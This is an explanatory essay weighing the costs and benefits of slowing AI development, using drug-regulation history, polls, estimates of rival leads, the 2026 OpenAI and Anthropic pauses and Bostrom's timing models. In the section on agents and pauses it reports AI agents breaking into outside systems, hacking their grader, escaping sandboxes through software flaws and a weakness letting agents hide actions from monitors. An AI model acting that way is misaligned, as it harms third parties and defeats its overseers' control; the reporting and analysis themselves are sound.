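Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing treatments. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 12,000 patients to detect that a drug cuts the share who die from 20 to 18 per cent. If the drug cuts it to 10 per cent, about 400 patients are enough. AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten some trials without any change to the rules. But researchers would still have to wait five years to see a side effect that takes five years to appear.

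### How late would a treatment be?

In this invented example, ordinary research takes 5 years to find a treatment, and testing and approval take another 7. AI finds treatments five times as fast but doesn't speed up testing or approval. The table shows when patients get the treatment, counting from the date AI would have become available without a slowdown.

| Situation on that date | AI arrives on time | AI arrives two years late | Extra wait |
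|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the treatment is just starting | 8 years | 9.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Researchers are one year from finding it | 7.2 years | 8 years | 0.8 years |
| Trials are about to start | 7 years | 7 years | None |
| Only AI can find it, which takes a year | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years |

When research is just starting, AI that arrives on time takes one year to find a treatment that would take people five, and the trials take 7 more. If AI arrives two years late, people do the first two years of research themselves, AI does the remaining three years' work in 0.6 years, and the trials still take 7 years.

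Trials are by far the longest stage in developing a treatment, which is why AI won't transform medicine overnight. But they add seven years whether or not AI is late, so they don't make up for a delay in finding the treatment. A two-year slowdown in AI research could still make patients wait longer for treatments that nobody has found yet.

Slow trials reduce the loss from waiting if they are slow because there are too few places to run them. Suppose hospitals can test only 100 drugs a year and already have hundreds waiting, so they will test 200 over the next two years whether or not AI adds more. Suppose also that 10% of ordinary drugs work. If drugs found with AI are no more likely to work, delaying AI by two years loses nothing in that time. But if 20% of them work and hospitals would have tested them first, the delay means 20 successful treatments instead of 40.

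The loss is greater if AI also speeds up trials, because a slowdown would then delay treatments that are about to start them. If AI halved the time trials take from seven years, such a treatment would reach patients after 3.5 years if AI arrived on time and after 4.5 years if it arrived two years late.

Who owns a developer affects which treatments it looks for. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) describes "orphan drugs", potentially useful medicines that companies didn't bring to the US market because approval would have cost more than sales could earn. A public developer could use AI to work on such drugs. Patients with rare diseases might then get a treatment sooner from a slower developer than from a faster one with no financial reason to make it.

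### Counting deaths from delay

Economists have argued for half a century about a similar choice between speed and safety in US drug regulation. Around 1960, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the US market under the existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress still responded with stricter rules in 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective. The FDA no longer had to decide on a drug within 180 days, and it gained control over how companies tested drugs on people.

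Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the average number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He used data from before 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the market for medicines and doctors' services. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962 without the 1962 law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

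Peltzman then estimated the value of the missing drugs from what buyers had paid for earlier ones, and subtracted the money that people no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. He also found little sign that the drugs approved after 1962 were more effective on average, and thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results. An AI developer that was slow without being more careful would similarly hold back useful products without improving the ones it released.

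Critics replied that the law may not have caused the whole fall. Gieringer notes that the decline began some months before the law took effect, that other countries saw similar declines, and that companies may have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. He adds that sales are a poor measure of health, because worthless medicines have often sold well. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly counters the first criticism. The United States introduced 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide decline can't explain the whole fall.

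Gieringer tried to count lives instead of money. He estimated how many people strict rules had protected by comparing the known victims of new drugs in the United States with those in countries with looser rules. He estimated how many people delay had harmed by working out how far new drugs had reduced deaths from diseases such as high blood pressure and stroke. He assumed that a delay postpones the whole benefit, so if a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year arrives a year late, 1,000 more people die.

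Gieringer estimated that new drugs reduced the yearly death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977. In a country of about 220 million, that is roughly 73,000 to 150,000 fewer deaths a year. If all those drugs had arrived a year later, about that many more people would have died. The range is wide because, for most diseases, he had to rely on death statistics and the opinions of medical experts to judge how much of the improvement came from drugs.

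Estimates of the deaths caused by delay can easily go wrong, as with beta blockers, which reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. According to Econlib, European patients could get these drugs from 1967 and Americans only from 1976, and experts estimated that they could save at least 10,000 lives a year. Over nine years, that would be at least 90,000 deaths. But the FDA had approved one beta blocker, propranolol, for narrower uses in the late 1960s. There was also no proof from large trials that beta blockers save lives after a heart attack until about 1981, so doctors wouldn't have given them to every suitable patient in 1967. The pharmacologist William Wardell made a similar estimate for another beta blocker, practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

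### Victims nobody can name

The parents of a baby harmed by thalidomide could find out what had happened and tell a newspaper. When someone dies of a heart attack that a drug still awaiting approval could have prevented, even the family doesn't know, because the death looks like any other heart attack. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on a website critical of the agency, argues that the mistake of approving a bad drug therefore corrects itself, while the mistake of delaying a good one can go unnoticed indefinitely. An official who wants to avoid blame will choose delay, even when it kills more people.

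A regulator or public developer that slows AI down might wait too long, because nobody could identify the patients who would have lived if a treatment had come two years sooner. A company has the opposite bias, because delay costs it sales.

But the records don't always make caution look worse than it is. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA so it can hire more staff and decide faster. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew at 56,000 years at most.

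One of those drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks. A count from the FDA's database of voluntary reports gives 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared patients' medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of those patients died, each losing about 16 years of life, the total loss was 630,000 to 1 million years of life. That is at least twice what Philipson and colleagues estimated faster approval had saved.

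The dispute isn't over. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx even with a slower process. But the argument depends on a single drug, which suggests that one rare, very large mistake can cancel years of gains from speed.

The worst possible mistake with AI would do far more harm than Vioxx did. The FDA's critics can say that approving a bad drug is an error people notice and correct, because doctors stop prescribing it. People also notice and correct many everyday harms from AI, so the case against delay applies fairly well to a tutoring system or a tool for reading scans, but not to a catastrophe.

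### What people say they would choose

A clear majority of Americans say in surveys that AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked about this in February 2026, and the polling company YouGov asked in July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC.

| Survey | Date and sample | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
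|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July 2026, US adults | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

People can say that AI is moving too fast without considering the drawbacks of slowing down, so survey questions that mention a drawback are more informative. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults said yes, 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

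Most voters polled also prefer caution when the drawback is falling behind another country. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

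Some of these majorities depend on how the question was worded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of likely voters chose mandatory safety standards and 14 per cent chose no regulation. But the institute campaigns for such standards, and it told respondents in the question that the standards would stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns on the issue, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that most of 2,051 adults wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely.

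None of these pollsters asked people whether they would accept a later cure in return for safer AI. Someone with a fatal illness might answer that question very differently from a healthy person. The CBS respondents hoped for medical breakthroughs and still wanted AI to slow down, but nobody told them how long a breakthrough might take. All of these surveys took place in the United States, while patients in every country would have to wait.

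People can want AI to slow down without wanting the government to build it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about 6 in 10 weren't confident that companies would develop it responsibly.

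## What if rivals do not wait?

AI companies often justify their speed by pointing to their rivals. If one developer slows down, another may build much the same system at about the same time and with less care. If this replacement objection is right, a slower developer gives the public little extra time and may leave it with a more dangerous system.

### A 12-month delay that moves the world's date by four months

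Suppose a careful company will finish a powerful system in month 24, and its closest rival will finish a similar one in month 28. The careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's has a 20 per cent chance. Either company can halve its own risk by waiting 12 months to do safety work, and a shorter wait reduces it by less.

| Who waits | First system arrives | Risk from the first system alone | Risk from both systems |
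|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | 10% | 28% |
| The careful company, for 3 months | Month 27 | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| The careful company, for 12 months | Month 28 | 20% | 24% |
| The rival, for 12 months | Month 24 | 10% | 19% |
| Both, for 12 months | Month 36 | 5% | 14.5% |

If the careful company alone waits 12 months, the first system arrives only four months later, because the rival finishes first. Whether the wait does harm depends on whether the first system's owner could prevent later systems from doing damage. If so, waiting 12 months doubles the risk by letting the rival win, and the careful company would do better to wait only three months and stay ahead. But if each system is a separate danger, the careful company's year of safety work still lowers the total risk from 28 to 24 per cent.

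When a rival replaces the slowed work, the delay also does less harm to the public. Patients who need a treatment that only the new system can find would get it four months late instead of 12. A critic therefore can't claim both that a company's slowdown is pointless because others will carry on and that it will delay medical progress by a year. The company is hurt more, since it ends up eight months behind its rival and probably loses customers.

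A developer that is already behind can't delay the arrival of advanced AI by waiting. A slow public developer that entered the field alongside the existing companies would be in this position unless it first caught up with them.

The example also treats the rival's date as fixed. Amodei thinks a leading company speeds up the whole field, so a leader that slows down may slow its followers too. If the rival took until month 31 because it couldn't learn from the careful company's work, the world would wait seven months instead of four. But the rival could also speed up once it saw a chance to win, and models of the race support both possibilities.

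### How long are the leads?

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to catch up if that developer stopped. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually estimate it from past results. They take a score that the leading model reached on a set of tests and count the months until a rival's model matched it.

Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 that a US Commerce Department analysis had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a looser figure of several months or more. Epoch AI has compared Chinese and American models using an index that combines many tests. It has also compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones.

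| Gap | Estimate | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Rarely more than a few months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement |
| Between US and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement |
| Between the US frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | May 2026 | Commerce Department analysis |
| Between US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average | January 2026 | Epoch AI's index |
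| Between closed and open models | About 3 months on average | October 2025 | Epoch AI's index |

Epoch's two averages cover different models and periods, so they don't show that open models are ahead of Chinese ones. DeepSeek usually lets people download its models, so the Commerce Department's figure of eight months is also a rough, more recent estimate for open models.

Some estimates compare scores instead of dates. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A small gap in scores could take a long or very short time to close, so these figures are weaker evidence of how long the lead is.

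The leads may be longer than the table suggests, because tests of released models miss the newer ones that companies use internally. Followers have also been catching up while leaders kept showing them what was possible, and they would lose that help if the leaders stopped. But a lead could disappear overnight if someone stole a copy of the leader's model.

On these figures, one US company can wait a few months before another passes it. If every US company waited, they might have about eight months before a Chinese developer caught up. Gan's 12-month limit on delay would be too long if the eight-month estimate is right.

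Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of US controls on chip exports. If that advantage lengthened the US lead in AI models, US developers could wait longer without being overtaken.

### Agents in other people's systems

By the autumn of 2026, the companies had stronger reasons to slow down than a year earlier, because some of their agents had entered outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Amodei notes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

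The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. UA.News, citing Euronews, reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that the two companies' agents also hacked US and Australian government websites. The Associated Press says, more mildly, that OpenAI's agents had "probed" the American sites.

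In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work twice between August and November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe what the companies did in August.

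| Developer | What it halted | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
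| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; no fixed date for releases |

OpenAI used its 11-day pause to attack its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape their restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents had moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired its systems and resumed training on 1 October.

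A short pause can therefore be useful when engineers have specific weaknesses to find and fix. It was harder for outsiders to judge whether this pause had lasted long enough. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

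Anthropic's delay was more cautious in one respect, because no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring over 100 more employees. It also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

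### Did anyone else slow down?

For a few weeks in the summer, it looked as if rival AI companies might wait. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in mid-August to a motor race in which drivers slow down behind a safety car. Racing drivers are required to slow down, but Siegler pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to do so.

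By autumn, Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amazon also introduced Ergo, a model that anyone can download, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian round-up of AI news.

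These releases show that Google and Amazon didn't stop, but not that they sped up to take advantage of the pauses. Developers usually start training a model months before releasing it, so Google had probably begun work on Gemini 4 before OpenAI's September pause. Outsiders don't know whether Google changed its training plans afterwards.

The other companies do not either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, backed shared safety standards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. The company also said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

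### Who wants to slow down, and who refuses

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever thinks the plan can work only internationally and warns that a bad version could make things worse.

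Amodei followed in September with a three-step proposal. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman replied that he agreed about the need to slow down, and OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators.

Others saw less need for a slowdown. In August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Nvidia's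 chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would receive fewer chip orders if fewer new models were built, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman.

President Trump refused to slow AI down. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, which could make them more careful without slowing them down. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

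The United States and China had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents a few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi. Such a channel could get a warning about an escaped agent to the other government faster. But neither government promised to limit what its developers build.

By the end of November, the two companies were asking for more than voluntary steps. Amodei set out principles for a federal law, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing, so a law may have a better chance in 2027.

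### Four ways to slow down

Developers could slow down individually, by agreement, under a national law or under a treaty. Each method covers more rivals than the one before, but requires more people to check one another's work.

| Method | What somebody has to check | Where it is likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| One developer holds back | Its training and its internal use of new models | A rival passes it, or its leaders change their minds |
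| Companies agree | The same things at every company, measured in the same way | Antitrust law forbids the deal, or a developer outside it takes the lead |
| National law | The same things, with inspectors who can stop a model | The agency is too weak or too close to the companies, or a foreign developer takes the lead |
| Treaty | Chips, data centres and possible secret projects in each country | A government cheats, or expects the other one to |

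A developer can slow down alone without permission, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. Evaluators embedded in the company are supposed to solve this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting such evaluators, but says neither company shows them everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

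### Why companies can't simply agree

Companies that agreed to slow down together would first need a common measure of how advanced their models are. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has promised to publish its results, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. A company could therefore appear to be within an agreed limit when it wasn't.

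The agreement might also break US antitrust law, even if the companies had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to train fewer models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

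Felstead lists several ways for companies to cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The agreed pause would slow development most directly, but it looks most like an illegal limit on output. In 2024, US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on lawful cooperation between competitors. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

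Companies can usually copy one another's restraint legally if each decides for itself. But that restraint is fragile, because any company can abandon it without breaking a promise.

Even a legal agreement would not cover developers that didn't join. Felstead lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share some safety information. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese company.

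### What a law could add

A national law would solve the antitrust problem and bind companies that don't want to slow down. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a dangerous frontier model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI adds that he would rather base limits on what a model can do than on computing power, but gives no specific thresholds.

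Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, so the law would require a wait about four to six times as long. The difference makes sense if the company is worried that rivals would take its place. If it were the only one to wait 90 days, it could lose most of a lead of a few months, but if every US company had to wait, none would fall behind another.

The law's effect would depend on how well it was enforced. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it treats as the real one.

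Critics also worry about who would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but not for controlling the officials who would hold power over it. He thinks large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep out competitors. In October, Semafor reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists responded to criticism by promising to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried because he thinks companies find it harder to get their way on issues the public is watching closely.

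### Beyond one country

Even a US law that worked perfectly would not bind Chinese developers. Supporters of racing conclude that strict rules are too risky for the United States, because leads in AI are short. Abiri draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that if rivals catch up within months anyway, a country that scraps its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. His argument is weaker if AI soon improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months is enough to win permanently.

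Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of what they build. They argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into competing, and Americans would be partly responsible for the replacement they fear.

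A treaty would be hard to verify because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres, which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more dangerous models each year. The United States would also have to agree on limits with China while restricting China's access to chips. These export controls may give US developers more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the aim is safety.

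### Can companies slow down under their present owners?

Two commercial companies slowed down in 2026, and one of them, Anthropic, announced its delay less than two weeks after listing its shares. Shareholders may mind less than people expect, because slowing down could save money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and only 27 per cent of that served paying customers, according to Világgazdaság. The other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research and free users, among other things. Cutting that spending by a fifth would save about $1.3 billion every six months.

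Anthropic's share price rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News. A broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay. Any lost sales would come later. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a delay beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

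Slowing down is most attractive to shareholders when every company does it, because each company saves money and none loses customers. Antitrust authorities are suspicious of agreements to slow down for the same reason. A company that slows down alone saves the same amount but may lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

The pauses were also short. Six weeks is less than the few months that usually separate the leading companies, so neither company has yet shown that it would keep waiting while a rival passed it. Both can also reverse their decisions whenever they like. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. But a company may be more willing to stop if it knows it can easily start again.

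A public or non-profit owner might delay building a system for longer, because it wouldn't depend on selling the best model. But others could still build that system. A law covering every developer in the country would stop domestic rivals from doing so, whoever owned them. Stopping foreign rivals would require an agreement with other countries, even if the government owned every domestic developer.

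Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. If it kept waiting while Google or OpenAI overtook it, that would be much better evidence of commercial restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

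## How long a delay is worth accepting?

Even if no rival took its place, a slower developer would be worth having only if the harm it avoided outweighed what people lost by waiting. The answer depends on whose losses count. Some people alive today would die before a delayed cure reached them. People not yet born would lose almost nothing if AI came a few years later, but they would never exist if humanity died out first.

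### Two answers from one philosopher

Nick Bostrom has written an influential argument for each side. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with an apparent case for hurrying. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of billions of stars to support an enormous number of happy lives, and a vast number of them are lost for every year it takes to spread into space.

But the stars will burn for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concluded that someone who counts future people equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk by one point. By the same reasoning, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by half a millionth of a percentage point, as long as nothing else destroys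 humanity during the delay.

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On that view, he argues for far shorter delays than he did in 2003. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the paper doesn't retract his earlier argument.

### Surgery, not Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

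His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. At that death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

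If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect.

Bostrom's threshold is so high because he assumes that people would live for another 1,400 years on average if superintelligence went well. If it only extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of it killing everyone were below 33 per cent. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases but not ageing should therefore accept a much lower risk than Bostrom's headline figure.

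### When to operate

A patient might also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5 per cent of the people who are waiting die (one in 40, to match the 40 years they have left). It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate afterwards and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. This launch level doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with, which affects only how long it takes to get there. Putting numbers into the formula gives these delays:

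| Risk falls each year by | Launch when risk is down to | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. A short delay is enough if the risk falls very fast, and if it barely falls, people die while they wait and gain almost no safety. In the top row, safety research is so slow that the model's best option is to launch a system with a 69 per cent chance of killing everyone.

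Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions about what people value. The next table shows the effect of adding them one at a time, when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also, people discount future years at 3 per cent | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also, life after superintelligence is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
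| Also, each extra year of life matters slightly less than the one before | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come, lengthens the best delay because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the decades people might lose in a disaster are close. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, the best delay gets shorter because people have a reason to want that life sooner.

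The last row allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they died at once or lived twice as long. Bostrom bases his estimate of this reluctance on studies in health economics, and it lengthens the acceptable delay by less than two years here. Someone who wanted near certainty before risking everyone's life would have to be far more cautious than the people in those studies.

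He also warns against choosing a fixed date. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best policy is to launch early when it keeps passing and late when it keeps failing. A fixed five-year delay would be too long for a safe system and might be too short for a dangerous one.

### Who gains from haste

An average conceals large differences between people. With the same 50 per cent risk, falling by 10 per cent a year, someone with 10 years left to live would do best to wait about four months. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years. (Both figures leave out discounting and risk aversion.)

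According to Bostrom, people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy generally gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. He argues that this is a further reason to hurry, since many ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off. This complicates the common idea that only rich technologists gain from speed. For example, a long pause supported by a comfortable 30-year-old could deprive an ill 75-year-old of their only chance of a cure.

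The opposite conclusion follows if people who reach about 70 have already had a full life and lose little by dying. The young would then have the stronger claim, and they would want to wait. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because very old people don't seem to share it. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

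If the officials in charge of a public developer are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to wait another decade, and a temporary delay could become permanent. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single powerful project or international body would have no competitors to stop it from delaying the launch.

### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who isn't yet alive. Häggström cares about future generations and thinks many other people do too, but Bostrom discusses people's concern only for children and parents who already exist. Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live rather than what they want. He suspects that most people would be appalled to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

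He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population consents. He doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The surgery analogy makes this omission more awkward, because operating on a conscious adult without permission is a crime, even if the operation raises the patient's life expectancy.

Bostrom writes that his models leave out much that matters and don't on their own support any particular policy. The 97 per cent figure shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk people ought to accept. Häggström isn't satisfied with this defence, and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when an executive or politician might act on it before the other half exists.

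Other critics object that the same arithmetic would justify mass killing. Suppose a government could, instead of risking everyone's life, kill 97 per cent of people at random and let the remaining 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would again be 42 years, so a rule based only on life expectancy would permit the killing. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet in one respect it is better than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

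Defenders can reasonably reply that deliberately killing some people to benefit others is morally worse than taking a risk that everyone shares, and that only the survivors of the lottery would benefit. But this reply relies on values that aren't in the equation, so anyone who uses it has accepted that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide which risks to take.

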